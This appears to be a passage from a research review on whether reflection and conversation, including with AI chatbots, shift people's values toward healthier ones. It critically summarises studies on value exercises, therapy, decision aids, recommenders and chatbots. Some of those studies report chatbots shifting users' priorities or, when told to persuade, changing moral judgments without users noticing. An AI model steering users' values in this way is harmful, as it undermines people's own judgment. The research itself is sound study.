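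The researchers had predicted that the programme would help the most materialistic adolescents, which makes this result more credible. But it appeared in only one of three measures of wellbeing. Nine hours of attention from adults might raise an adolescent's self-esteem whatever the subject, and the comparison group received nothing comparable. The programme also criticized materialism openly, so some adolescents may have learned which answers to give. The analysis left out 21 of the 92 families who began, some because they had attended only one session, which weakens the randomized comparison.

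Even so, this study comes closer than most to showing a healthier shift. The change was still visible ten months after the last session, and one part of wellbeing improved for some participants. Nobody asked the adolescents whether they were glad of the change. Because the programme argued against materialism, the study is evidence that moving someone away from it may help them, but it doesn't show that they would move that way unprompted.

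### Exercises that promote a chosen value

Much shorter exercises can also change how people rate their values. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 25 experiments that used Schwartz's theory, most of them with university students. Fourteen tried to change self-transcendence values alone. The experiments generally found a significant change, on average small to medium in size.

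Several of these studies follow the model in Bardi and Goodwin's *The Dual Route to Value Change* (2011). On the automatic route, a cue such as a song or picture reminds a person of a value and makes it seem more important for a while. On the effortful route, a person thinks about her priorities and revises them. The model predicts that automatic changes will fade unless the cue recurs or the person starts to think about the value. It lists five things that can start a change: cues in the surroundings, adapting to a new setting, identifying with someone, wanting to be consistent, and direct persuasion.

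Self-confrontation relies on people's wish to be consistent. Milton Rokeach, an American social psychologist, developed the method in the 1960s. He had students rank 18 values and then showed them that students at their university, on average, ranked freedom first and equality eleventh. He suggested that this meant they cared more about their own freedom than about other people's. Students who were dissatisfied with what their own rankings implied could then revise them. More than a year later, students who had gone through this still ranked equality higher, and they were more likely than a comparison group to respond to an appeal from a civil rights organization.

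Russo and colleagues describe a later version in which 175 British students saw an invented ranking of values that they believed came from their peers. Each of four groups saw a different set of values at the top. The students then read a short essay in favour of those values and wrote about why their peers might hold them. Overall, the promoted values rose and the opposite ones fell. This happened for power and achievement as well as for concern for others, so the direction of change depended on which values the researchers promoted, and nothing in the procedure favoured wellbeing.

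In *Convincing Yourself to Care About Others*, Arieli, Grant and Sagiv (2014) tested a half-hour session that promoted benevolence, the wish to help and care for others, without invented feedback. Students read evidence that helping others has benefits and that people are kinder than most of us suppose. They ticked off helpful things they had done, described one occasion when they had helped, and wrote an essay to persuade others that benevolence matters. A comparison group did similar exercises about whether personality can change. Across three experiments with a total of 142 students, benevolence rose in both the United States and Israel. The Israeli students also became more willing to volunteer, and in the last experiment the rise in benevolence was still present four weeks later.

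Students who had just written an essay praising benevolence could hardly rate it low a few minutes later, so their willingness to volunteer is useful additional evidence. The four-week result makes a passing mood an unlikely explanation, though it comes from only 58 students. Arieli and colleagues did not set out to measure whether the students' lives went better, and a student who gives more time to others might be happier or more tired.

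Effects of this size are not hard to produce. The table gives results from Russo and colleagues as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| What participants did | What rose | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| Looked at ten pictures of Western culture | Self-enhancement and openness to change | 0.40 |
| Looked at ten pictures of Chinese culture | Self-transcendence and conservation | 0.43 |
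| Watched scenes from the film *Into the Wild* | Universalism | 0.40 |
| Completed the half-hour benevolence session | Self-transcendence | 0.53, and 0.43 after four weeks |
| Wrote for or against equality, then answered an attack on it | Equality | 0.57 |

Participants in the picture experiment knew both cultures well, and the culture shown in the pictures affected which values rose. That change isn't good evidence that ten pictures had shown them what was good for them, and the same caution applies when a conversation shifts someone's ratings by about 0.4.

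Some of the experiments bear more directly on Rogers's claim that acceptance makes people more caring. In three of them, participants looked at pictures of supportive people or remembered being comforted by a parent, and then rated concern for others as more important, which fits his claim. But in other experiments, thinking about one's own death also raised concern for others, in one series mainly among people who had put their own interests first. If both comfort and fear can have this effect, the rise is weak evidence that people develop better values when they feel safe.

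Russo and colleagues found that only two of the 25 experiments showed whether a change lasted. They warn that unsuccessful experiments often go unpublished, which would make exercises look more effective than they are. They suggest that long experience may be the strongest influence, and point to large changes among people who spent 180 days in a sealed habitat in China, but there were only four of them, so this is little more than an anecdote.

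People may be more likely to keep a new priority if they enjoy acting on it. In *Adherence to Personal Resolutions Across Time, Culture, and Goal Domains*, Woolley, Giurge and Fishbach followed Americans' New Year's resolutions for a year. People tended to choose resolutions as a means to something else, but how rewarding they found the activity itself better predicted whether they kept them. The same pattern appeared among adults in China and in a two-week study that counted Americans' steps. This suggests that the late-night user is more likely to keep seeing her friends if she enjoys their company than if she does it because loneliness is bad for her health.

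### Exercises that only ask

Few of these experiments avoid steering participants toward particular values. One by Hirose, included in the review by Russo and colleagues, comes close. It is based partly on Rogers's ideas. Participants rated the importance of a list of values, imagined how they would feel if they achieved each one, and rated how pleasant that would be. They then rated the importance of the values again, without being told which to prefer.

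The ratings rose immediately, but three months later the increase remained only for protecting the environment, social justice and social order. Russo and colleagues suggest that political debate in Japan at the time may have kept some of these values in people's minds. The result gives little support to the idea that reflection leads people toward their own wellbeing, since none of the three values is mainly about a person's own life. A general rise in ratings also might not change any decision. If the late-night user rates both friendship and excitement one point higher, she has no more reason than before to leave the chatbot.

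Lekes, Hope, Gouveia and colleagues (2012) combined asking people about their values with teaching them about values in a four-week experiment with 113 people. One group learned the difference between intrinsic and extrinsic values, wrote about two of their intrinsic values, and reflected on them every week. A comparison group did parallel exercises about the details of daily life. The group that reflected on values came to prioritize intrinsic values more, and wellbeing improved among those who engaged with the exercise. Participants chose the two values themselves, but only from the kind the researchers believed to be healthy, so someone whose considered priority was financial security after years of debt would have had to leave it out.

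Schools have tried purer forms of asking on a much larger scale. *Values and Teaching* (Raths, Harmin and Simon, 1966) set out a method that spread through American classrooms in the 1970s. Teachers asked pupils what they prized, what alternatives they had considered and whether they acted on their choices, and were supposed to avoid moralizing. Something counted as a value only if the pupil had chosen it freely after thinking about the consequences, was proud of it and acted on it repeatedly.

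Lockwood's 1978 review of moral education programmes found little dependable evidence that values clarification changed pupils' values or self-esteem. Leming, reviewing the research in the 1980s, reached similarly discouraging conclusions. Many of the studies were weak, so they could have missed a modest benefit. Defenders could also argue that the method aims to make pupils clearer about their values, so unchanged values do not show that it failed. But they would then be giving up the claim that clarification improves what people want.

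The classroom results still count somewhat against Rogers's view, because the method offered some of the freedom from judgment he recommended. He could reply that a worksheet in front of thirty classmates is a poor substitute for an accepting relationship. A pupil who wants her friends' approval may be least honest when she has to say in public what she values.

### When examining one's reasons does harm

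Asking people why they value something can change how important they consider it. *Values as truisms* (Maio and Olson, 1998) argues that values are beliefs that nearly everyone shares and hardly anyone questions, so people have few arguments ready to support them. In the experiments, students who listed their reasons for considering certain values important or unimportant then changed their ratings of those values. A comparison group listed reasons for liking or disliking various drinks. The effect disappeared when the researchers supplied arguments for the values.

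This suggests that some changes after reflection come from having little to say, and not necessarily from new insight. Someone who has always valued friendship may struggle to explain why and then rate it differently. The arguments available to people also matter. In other experiments that Russo and colleagues review, students who had already written about equality were better able to defend it against an essay attacking it, while students who only read an attack on equality became less favourable to it. An assistant that asks a person for her reasons and then supplies a few of its own could therefore considerably influence the outcome.

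Social psychologist Timothy Wilson and colleagues found that analysing reasons can also lead people to choose things they like less. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993), students looked at some posters and took one home. Those who had first written down why they liked or disliked each poster were more likely than the others to choose a humorous poster over a reproduction of a famous painting. By phone about three weeks later, they also reported being less satisfied with their choice.

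Wilson suggests that people write down reasons that are easy to put into words, which are not always the ones that matter. People can easily say why a caption is funny, but have difficulty saying why they like a Monet. The written reasons shape the preference for a short time, and then the old feeling returns. An earlier experiment by Wilson and Schooler had a similar result. Tasters who simply rated five strawberry jams agreed fairly well with trained experts, with a correlation of 0.55, but the correlation was 0.11 for tasters who first analysed their reasons.

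Choosing how to live is different from choosing a poster. Wilson's research also suggests that people who know a subject well are less prone to the effect, and most people know their friends well. But the late-night user could still make this kind of mistake. If she has to justify how she spends her evenings, she may find it easier to explain that the chatbot answers at any hour than to say what she gets from sitting with an old friend.

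Rogers asked people to attend to their feelings rather than list reasons. He describes a client who put his head in his hands, asked himself what he was feeling, and waited quietly until he knew. Rogers says that a person's feelings and intuitions may be wiser than his mind. So the poster experiment counts against asking people to justify their preferences, but it doesn't show whether attending to feelings would help.

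Clarification can also be painful when it succeeds. *The Complexities of "Minding the Gap"* (2019) reports an experiment designed to make people notice differences between their values and their behaviour. It succeeded for behaviour involving concern for others and openness to change, and people who saw themselves as failing to act on their values had lower wellbeing. The woman who realizes that she has not seen her friends for a month may feel worse that evening than if nobody had asked. That may be worth it if she then calls one of them, but otherwise she has learned something true and gained only discomfort from it. A survey taken right after the conversation would be too early to show which of these happened.

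### Clients who come to share their therapist's values

In a conversation with one trusted person, that person's own values may also influence the outcome. In a 1955 study, David Rosenthal compared the moral views of 12 patients and their therapists on sex, aggression and authority before and after therapy. The patients who improved most tended to move toward their therapist's views, while those who did not improve tended to move away. Later studies often found a similar relationship, especially when the therapists judged who had improved.

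The relationship has at least three possible explanations. Patients who trust their therapists may be more likely both to adopt their values and to recover. Therapists may also overestimate improvement in patients who have come to agree with them. Rogers would offer a more hopeful explanation, that if therapists tend to be psychologically mature, patients who mature will come to resemble them without copying them.

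Comparing therapists with different values could help separate Rogers's explanation from the explanation that therapists pass on their own values. Suppose the late-night user sees a therapist who prizes independence, and a similar woman sees one who prizes family life. The two women should move in the same direction if Rogers is right, and apart if they are taking on their therapists' values. When most therapists in a study share a profession, an education and many opinions, researchers cannot distinguish the explanations by checking whether each patient's values move toward her own therapist's. To avoid bias, someone who does not know the therapist's values would also need to judge whether the patients improved.

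Even a well-meaning therapist who avoids giving advice can influence a client's values by responding more warmly when the client talks about independence than about duty. Rogers's list favors self-direction over meeting other people's expectations, which many people from close-knit families or religious communities would see as one view of a good life among several. If a client became happier by caring less about her parents' wishes, Rogers might see the change as maturity, while her parents might see it as a loss.

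### Clarification in medical decisions

Medicine uses values clarification with a more limited aim. A decision aid is a leaflet, website or guided conversation that explains a patient's options and often helps her work out which of their effects matter most to her. For example, a woman with early breast cancer may be able to choose between having her breast removed and having only the lump removed, followed by radiotherapy, with similar chances of survival. The aid might include an exercise in which she considers how much she cares about keeping her breast and avoiding weeks of radiotherapy. It is meant to help her choose the treatment that fits her values, not to change them, so it can succeed for two patients who make opposite choices.

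Holly Witteman and her colleagues reviewed the design of values clarification exercises in 2016 and pooled trials of them in *Clarifying Values* (2021). Adding an explicit exercise reduced the share of choices that conflicted with patients' values by about 4 percentage points. It also reduced decisional conflict (uncertainty and discomfort about the choice) by about 0.2 standard deviations. Methods that calculate how well each option matches the patient's stated priorities did better than others at producing choices that matched patients' values.

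These gains are small, but they come from real decisions and from trials with comparison groups. The trials judge success by whether a patient's choice fits the values she reports, so researchers don't have to decide which values are healthy. The weakness of this standard is that it relies on those reports. If a patient already leans toward surgery and rates its advantages highly for that reason, her choice will fit her ratings even if the exercise did not help her. If the wording of the questions changes her ratings, a choice that fits them may not fit what she cared about before. Trials can reduce these problems by measuring values separately from the exercise and asking patients months later whether they regret their decision.

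A choice that matches a patient's values can still turn out badly. A woman with breast cancer may choose mastectomy because she dreads radiotherapy, then find a year later that she minds losing her breast far more than she expected. The decision aid would have worked as intended, since she knew the facts and acted on her priorities. To help her predict what she would mind, it would have needed to include the experiences of women who had already made each choice, and she would still have had to judge how similar she was to them.

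## Experiments in which people discuss their values with an AI

A therapist's influence is hard to separate from a client's own reflection, because no two clients get quite the same therapist. The two are easier to separate with a chatbot, because researchers can give hundreds of people the same model with the same instructions, change one instruction, and see whether people's answers change.

### A thinking partner that takes no side

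In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Hasibur Rahman, Malak Sadek and Smit Desai tested whether talking with a chatbot changes people's priorities when the chatbot has not been instructed to change them. They randomly assigned 200 US adults, 50 to a group, to talk with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, or to read a fixed AI-written text. Each participant worked through three dilemmas from real Reddit posts asking for advice, all of which set the writer's interests against other people's. One writer was wondering whether to take a better-paid job in another city or stay in a city they and their partner both liked. Another, aged 23, had signed a lease two hours away from his family, who relied on him for half the rent and most of the care of a younger sibling.

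In each of the experiment's three phases, participants read one dilemma, wrote at least 30 words of advice and filled in a values questionnaire. The first and third phases involved no AI. In the second, three of the groups discussed the dilemma with a chatbot before writing their advice.

All three chatbots had the same instructions, which were to act as a "thinking partner" to the reader, "never telling them what to recommend and never settling it for them". The instructions named no values and barred the chatbots from arguing for any. Every conversation began with the same ready-made message asking what was worth weighing, so that participants did not start by revealing an opinion the chatbot could flatter. Participants then typed freely and could move on after five messages or ten minutes.

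The fourth group read a text of about 350 words that restated considerations already in the dilemma. The researchers had compiled it from answers by the same three models. Participants saw it in the same window, under the same "thinking partner" label, but could not reply. The experiment therefore measures what a conversation adds to reading AI-written text.

The questionnaire was based on Schwartz's theory. It describes people in short portraits, and participants rate each one from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). The researchers split its 57 portraits into three sets of 19 and used a different set in each phase, so participants could not simply repeat their earlier answers. Some people give high ratings to everything, so the researchers also subtracted each person's average rating from her scores. The remainder shows which values she ranks above others. From this they calculated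 a personal-focus score:

personal focus = (4O + 3E) / 7 − (5C + 5T) / 10.

O is openness to change, E is self-enhancement, C is conservation and T is self-transcendence. Each value's weight is its number of portraits. A positive score means a person cares more about her own interests than about other people and the social order, and a negative score means the opposite. If the late-night user scored 0.3, −0.8, 0 and 0.6 on the four values, her personal focus would be −0.47. The four groups began with averages between −0.29 and −0.47.

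Personal focus rose 0.43 points more among people who talked with ChatGPT than among those who read the fixed text. The difference was 0.38 points for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini. In standard deviations (d), these shifts are 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37, about as large as those from exercises designed to promote a chosen value.

Self-enhancement, which covers achievement and power, rose by 0.54 to 0.59 points. Multiplied by its weight of 3/7, this adds about 0.24 to the personal-focus score, more than half of the shift in every group. Self-transcendence scores fell, largely because participants' average rating of all the portraits, which is subtracted from their raw ratings, went up. Their raw ratings of self-transcendence changed little. The conversations therefore seem to have made people care more about achievement and power without making them care much less about others.

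The shift had faded by the next task. After a new dilemma with no AI, the three groups differed from the readers by between −0.06 and +0.08 points, which is consistent with no difference. That last phase took only about six minutes. The gap closed partly because the readers' personal focus kept rising slightly, and partly because the scores of the people who had talked with a chatbot fell by 0.20 to 0.27 points.

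A change this brief cannot count as a shift toward healthier preferences, whatever its direction. It could still matter if someone makes a decision while it lasts. A person who accepts the job in the other city that same evening may already be committed when her priorities return to normal.

### What a shift toward personal focus can imply

Rahman and colleagues did not measure wellbeing, so their experiment cannot show whether the shift was good for anyone. Earlier research on values does not settle the question either. Researchers who consider achievement healthy consider power unhealthy, but the team analysed only the four broad values, one of which combines the two. A participant who came to care more about doing her job well would therefore look the same as one who came to want authority over others.

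The same shift could also help one person and harm another. Someone like the 23-year-old may need to give his own life more weight, while someone who already neglects her family for work probably does not. For the late-night user, putting herself first could mean protecting her sleep or caring even less about whether her friends miss her.

The result counts against the idea that people who think carefully with a neutral partner come to care more about relationships and personal growth. In the studies by Sheldon and colleagues, people who rated their goals a second time moved toward these intrinsic goals. Here the main change was in ambition, though the two sets of studies used different questionnaires and the dilemmas may have affected the answers.

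Rahman and colleagues suggest that the direction of the shift comes from the chatbots. The output of commercial language models tends to reflect the priorities of Western, educated and wealthy populations, which place relatively high value on autonomy and achievement. All three models moved people in nearly the same direction, as we would expect if this explanation were right. Researchers could test it directly by measuring how much of each conversation was about ambition and how much was about other people.

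The conversation groups also spent about 3.7 minutes longer on the second phase than the readers, and they had to put their thoughts into words. Perhaps anyone who spends several extra minutes writing about a dilemma becomes more focused on personal interests. A comparison group that wrote private notes for the same length of time could show whether the chatbot's replies caused the change.

Participants' opinions of the chatbots did not reliably predict how much their priorities shifted. A user's satisfaction with a conversation is therefore poor evidence that her priorities stayed the same.

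People's values shifted the same way on average, but the researchers did not detect that people had come to rank their values more similarly. They measured how far each person's profile of four values was from the average profile of the others in the group. They separated a profile's direction, which is the values a person puts first, from its magnitude, which is how sharply the person ranks some values above others. Compared with the readers, people who had talked with a chatbot showed no clear change in how much their directions varied, though the experiment could have missed a modest convergence. The variation in magnitude, however, had fallen by 39 percent of its original level by the third phase.

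The advice that participants wrote followed a similar pattern. It resembled their own conversation more than it resembled another participant's conversation with the same chatbot about the same dilemma, so people picked up words and ideas from the exchange. But the conversations differed from one another, and the advice within a group did not become detectably more alike.

### Chatbots with instructions to persuade

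A chatbot that argues for a position can have a longer-lasting effect. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 young adults in Hong Kong judge eight cases of misbehaviour, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Participants rated each case from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral), talked with a chatbot for five minutes, and rated the case again. In four cases, the chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. In the other four, it chatted about neutral subjects, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

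The table gives average ratings for the 26 people who had all three kinds of conversation and returned two weeks later.

| What the chatbot did | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Argued for leniency | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Talked about something else | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

The ratings moved in whichever direction the chatbot argued and were still different two weeks later. The changes between the second and third ratings are small enough to be chance, although the abstract describes the effect as growing stronger over time.

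The chatbot always argued toward the middle of the scale, and extreme first ratings tend to move that way anyway when people rate something twice, so some of the change might have happened without its arguments. The neutral conversations are a weak check on this because they included cases with both high and low first ratings, and movements in opposite directions cancel out in an average. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule out this explanation. The study cannot rule out that thinking about a case for five minutes contributed to the change, because the neutral conversations were about other subjects.

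Participants found the persuasive chatbot about as likable and convincing as the neutral one. Teng and colleagues conclude that participants were unaware of its influence, but someone can notice that a chatbot is arguing with them and still like it.

The direction was chosen without regard to which judgment was better for the participant or anyone else. The experiment is therefore evidence that a chatbot can change moral judgments, but gives no reason to expect improvement.

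These changes lasted two weeks, while those in the thinking-partner experiment faded within minutes. The difference may come from what each study asked. Teng and colleagues asked about the same eight cases again, so participants could remember the arguments or their own last answers. Rahman and colleagues asked new questions about general priorities after a new dilemma. An argument about a manager's relative could permanently change someone's opinion of that case without changing how much they care about fairness.

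In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 336 Americans rated on an eight-point scale how much they wanted to cut or raise defence spending, exchanged at least six messages with a chatbot, and then rated their preference again. One chatbot argued for cuts and another for increases, and both appealed to the responsible use of public money. A third chatbot had instructions to stay neutral.

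Support for spending fell by 0.44 points after people talked with the chatbot that argued for cuts, fell by 0.25 after the neutral chatbot, and rose by 0.18 after the chatbot that argued for increases. According to the paper's abstract, both persuasive chatbots had an effect relative to the neutral one, but the difference was statistically clear only for the chatbot that argued for increases. Because every participant talked with a chatbot, the experiment cannot show whether the neutral conversation caused the 0.25-point fall or whether people would have changed their answers anyway.

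Wise and colleagues also report a backfire effect, in which people move away from the position a chatbot argues for. Among conservatives, 34 percent came to favour more spending after the chatbot argued for cuts. But 26 percent did so after talking with the neutral chatbot, a difference of only three people in groups of 35. Among liberals, 11 percent came to favour less spending after the chatbot argued for more, compared with 13 percent after the neutral one. The paper's higher backfire figures also include people who kept the same rating but defended it more forcefully.

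These numbers are weak evidence of backfire, so they give little reason to fear that a chatbot arguing for an earlier bedtime would make the late-night user stay up later out of defiance. However, people may react differently to advice about their own habits than to arguments about public spending.

### Reflective dialogues for a personal reward model

Other researchers use conversation to help people work out what they mean by a value they already hold. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) built a system that interviews a person about a value and then uses the interview as that person's own reward model. In their first study, 21 people from the University of Waterloo watched recordings of a game in which four farmers each own a quarter of a six-by-six grid and a blue farmer moves around it picking apples. The participants judged whether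 the blue farmer was behaving respectfully.

The system first sorts the recordings into groups of similar ones and shows the person a typical example from each group. She says whether the farmer is respectful and why. A language model then guesses what her answers depend on and suggests other things to consider. In an example from the researchers' earlier paper on the system, *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024), the model guesses that she cares whether the farmer stays in his own orchard, and suggests that she might also consider whether he picks up rubbish or steals apples. She can accept or reject these ideas, and if they change her mind, she can go back over the first recordings.

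The system then looks for the recording it is least sure about. If it gives "respectful" a probability of p and "disrespectful" a probability of 1 − p, its uncertainty is

U = 1 − |p − (1 − p)|.

A recording with p = 0.5 has an uncertainty of 1, and one with p = 0.9 has an uncertainty of 0.2. The person explains what she thinks of the most uncertain recording, and her answer becomes part of the interview. To judge a new recording, the language model reads the whole interview and predicts whether she would call the farmer respectful.

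In the second study, researchers asked nine people what a driverless car should do in dilemmas where someone will be harmed. In both studies, participants labelled 50 test cases after the dialogue, and the researchers checked how well different methods predicted those labels. Guessing would be right about half the time.

| Method | Respectful farmer | Driverless car |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
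| Examples and explanations, without reflective dialogue | 59% | 53% |
| Simple neural network, 30 labels from one person | 59% | 79% |
| Simple neural network, 30 labels from every person | 48% | 77% |

The language model did better with the dialogue than without it, and the dialogue needed only four examples in the first study and six in the second. It was most useful for judging respect, because participants disagreed about what respect is. They relied on 12 features of the farmer's behaviour, and only one pair of participants used the same set. A network trained on everyone's labels was no better than guessing. Participants agreed more about the car, where the ordinary networks with 30 labels per person did better than the dialogue. The language model was GPT-3.5, which is now very old, so a current model might get more from the same interview.

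In interviews afterwards, some participants said the system's suggestions had led them to revise their definitions of respect. Blair and colleagues see this as a benefit of reflection, and it may well be, since a person who had never thought about the rubbish might be glad that someone mentioned it.

But it makes the accuracy figures harder to interpret. If a participant adopts the idea about rubbish, her later labels may be easier to predict because she has moved toward the system's suggestion, like the simulated users whose assistants pulled them toward a stored estimate. Collecting labels before the dialogue would show how much her definition had changed, and collecting them again a month later would show whether she kept the new one.

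### Whether a change of value is a gain in wisdom

Even a perfect prediction of someone's new answers would not show that the new answers are better than the old ones. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) had people judge directly whether one value was an improvement on another. They recruited 500 Americans representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three difficult questions that someone might ask ChatGPT. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, and another from a parent whose son would not do his homework.

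GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what ChatGPT should consider when answering. If she replied with a slogan, it asked about a choice in her life and what she had paid attention to when making it. It summarized her answers as a short list of things to attend to, called a "values card", and she could ask it to change the card.

The researchers define one value as wiser than another, in a given situation, if a person who learns to choose by the first no longer needs the second. This could be because the first value clarifies what was important about the second, or balances it with other concerns. They showed each participant three stories about imaginary people who moved from one value to another, and asked whether the person in each story had become wiser. In one story, a parent who values discipline realizes that he wanted it for the sake of achievement and personal growth, and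 that curiosity can be a more powerful source of both.

When most participants agreed that a change was a gain in wisdom, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. This "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows. They ranked the values with PageRank, a method developed for ranking web pages, which scores a value higher if the values it improves on also improve on others.

The judgments were fairly consistent, since the arrows formed only one small loop. PageRank, unlike a simple vote count, raised the position of "informed autonomy", the value most often expressed by participants who had had or considered an abortion. This is some evidence that the method can identify values held by people with relevant experience, though it is only one example. When shown their own value's position, 89 percent of participants thought it was fair.

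However, GPT-4 both conducted the interviews and wrote the stories, and the researchers designed its prompts to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. For each pair of values, GPT-4 first stated what both were really about, then explained what the imaginary person had come to understand. Participants were therefore given an argument for the change as well as a description of it. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people and say more work is needed to find out how much.

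Reversing the stories would be a good test. A parent who had always encouraged curiosity might notice that his son never finishes anything, and realize that discipline would help the boy get further with what interests him. If most people approved of this story too, their judgments would depend largely on how the story was told. If they approved only of the change from discipline to curiosity, the arrow would be better evidence that they really prefer one value to the other.

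The interview can also shape the result. In a transcript that Klingefjord and colleagues include, a Christian participant first says that the girl would be committing murder by having an abortion. After asking several questions about the participant's life and faith, GPT-4 writes a card that says ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. She objects that she cannot encourage people to follow a false religion. GPT-4 explains twice that the card is about her own values, and she accepts it, "but only with fellow Christians". The card in the transcript includes neither this condition nor her original claim that abortion is wrong. The interview has replaced a claim about what everyone should do with a milder one about respecting each user's beliefs.

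These judgments are still closer to informed endorsement than a changed rating is, because participants saw a reason for each change and could reject it. But a participant can approve of an imaginary person's change without making it herself, and making it would not necessarily improve her life. The late-night user might read about a woman who learns to value rest over doing as she pleases in the evenings, agree that she has become wiser, and still stay up until one.

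### Motivational interviewing for smokers

Smoking is an easier case, because there is little dispute that smoking less is healthier and researchers can check whether people change their behaviour. Several teams have built chatbots that use motivational interviewing, a style of counselling for people who are unsure about changing a habit. The counsellor asks open questions, reflects back what the client says, and draws out the client's own reasons for change.

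*Generation of Backward-Looking Complex Reflections for a Motivational Interviewing–Based Smoking Cessation Chatbot* describes an early test by Almusharraf and colleagues, in which 97 people talked with a scripted chatbot of this kind. One week later, their confidence that they could quit had risen by an average of 0.8 on an 11-point scale. The test compared people with their own earlier answers, so a week of thinking about quitting may have caused part of the rise. Greater confidence also doesn't guarantee that someone will stop smoking.

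*Chatting your way to quitting* reports what smokers did after using a cessation chatbot. By the study's measures, 18.6 percent stayed continuously abstinent, and 37.3 percent had not smoked in the previous seven days. The second figure can include people who relapsed and then stopped again. Cravings also fell. Some of these smokers would probably have quit without a chatbot, and the researchers call for randomized trials.

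Users' experience of the chatbot got worse during the study, but this apparently didn't affect the outcomes. If so, a developer who judged the chatbot by users' approval could have abandoned it while it was still helping users.

Even a randomized trial might not show which part of the conversation helped. *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot* (2025) describes MIBot, a chatbot for smokers that began with scripted dialogue and now uses GPT-4o to write its replies. MIBot's developers built one version without reflections to measure what reflections add. In the thinking-partner experiment, a similar comparison could separate the effect of the chatbot's replies from the effect of answering questions.

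A counsellor who uses motivational interviewing can steer a client by responding more fully to some of her reasons than to others. Many people would accept this to help someone quit smoking because they agree on the goal. They might object if a chatbot used the same technique on someone deciding whether to have a child or leave her religion.

Studies of these chatbots cannot show that open-ended conversation leads people toward healthier preferences, because the designers chose the goal beforehand. The chatbots may help people make changes they already want. For example, the late-night user says she wants more sleep, so a chatbot could ask her what her mornings are like after a late night and what was different on the nights when she stopped at eleven. Her usage log for the following weeks would show whether she went to bed earlier.

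## Recommender experiments comparing clicks with stated wishes

A recommender system picks the next article, post or video for a user. Engineers can train it on what users click or on what they say they want to see. Researchers can keep the items and the algorithm fixed, change only what the system learns from, and find out which kind of preference serves people better. Chatbots are harder to compare because two chatbots with different aims also differ in the tone, length and arguments of their replies.

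A recommender that learns from clicks will probably differ from one that learns from stated wishes. In Kleinberg and colleagues' two-system model, clicks mix impulse with considered choice. *Recommended Selves* (2026) adds that behaviour cannot reveal which preferences people would like to have, so a recommender that serves those wishes would almost have to ask about them. But a system that asks may improve someone's feed just by measuring her existing preferences better, without changing what she wants.

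### Actual and ideal preferences for news

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) first showed 898 people 52 social media posts linking to news articles. For each article, people rated on a 100-point scale how much they "actually" wanted to read it and how much they would "ideally" want to. They also said how likely they were to read it now and to save it for later. The researchers then trained models to predict the actual and ideal ratings of ten articles from the read-now and save-for-later answers about the other 42.

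In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants answered only the read-now and save-for-later questions about the 42 posts. The system then recommended one of the ten remaining articles to each person. Depending on random assignment, this was the article it predicted they most wanted to read, the one it predicted they would ideally most want to read, or an arbitrary one. Both kinds of personalized recommendation did better than the arbitrary one on every measure.

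The table compares the two personal versions among the 2,504 people for whom those versions would have picked different articles. Everyone read the recommended article, including those who had not chosen to, so the later ratings don't come only from willing readers. Ratings are on a seven-point scale.

| Measure | Fitted to actual preferences | Fitted to ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
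| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

People enjoyed the articles less when the recommender was fitted to their ideal preferences rather than their actual ones, but they felt better off for having read them. If wellbeing means enjoyment, the version fitted to actual preferences may therefore be better, at least during those few minutes of reading. The ideal version was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, and the other version was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal. Someone who says she would ideally read about saving money will probably also say that reading about it made her better off, so part of the reported benefit may come from people answering two similar questions consistently.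 The experiment did not track whether people went on to save money. People were also slightly more willing to return to the ideal version, but this was a stated intention, and their actual visits might differ.

Khambatta and colleagues mainly show the benefit of measuring existing preferences differently, since participants already had their ideals when they arrived. One result may reflect a change in preferences. Among people who read an article they had not chosen, those given the ideal article rated their likelihood of reading similar articles in future 0.27 points higher than those given the other one. Perhaps people can acquire a taste by trying what they think they should read. But people who had chosen their article showed no such effect. The researchers had not predicted this difference between reluctant and willing readers, and it was only borderline significant. The two groups of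 reluctant readers also differ, because 60 percent of people turned down the ideal article and 48 percent turned down the other.

### What an engagement ranking selects

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied Twitter's algorithm, which ranked tweets mainly by how likely the user was to reply, retweet, linger or otherwise engage. In February 2023, 806 users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed together and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it and how it made them feel.

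Participants rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall than the latest ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets 0.18 lower. Those political tweets expressed much more anger (0.75 standard deviations), and the algorithm's selection made readers feel worse about their political opponents (0.17). Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm on. Engagement and stated wishes therefore did differ in this audit, but largely over politics. If the algorithm had mostly catered to impulses that people reject, participants should have rated its tweets lower overall too.

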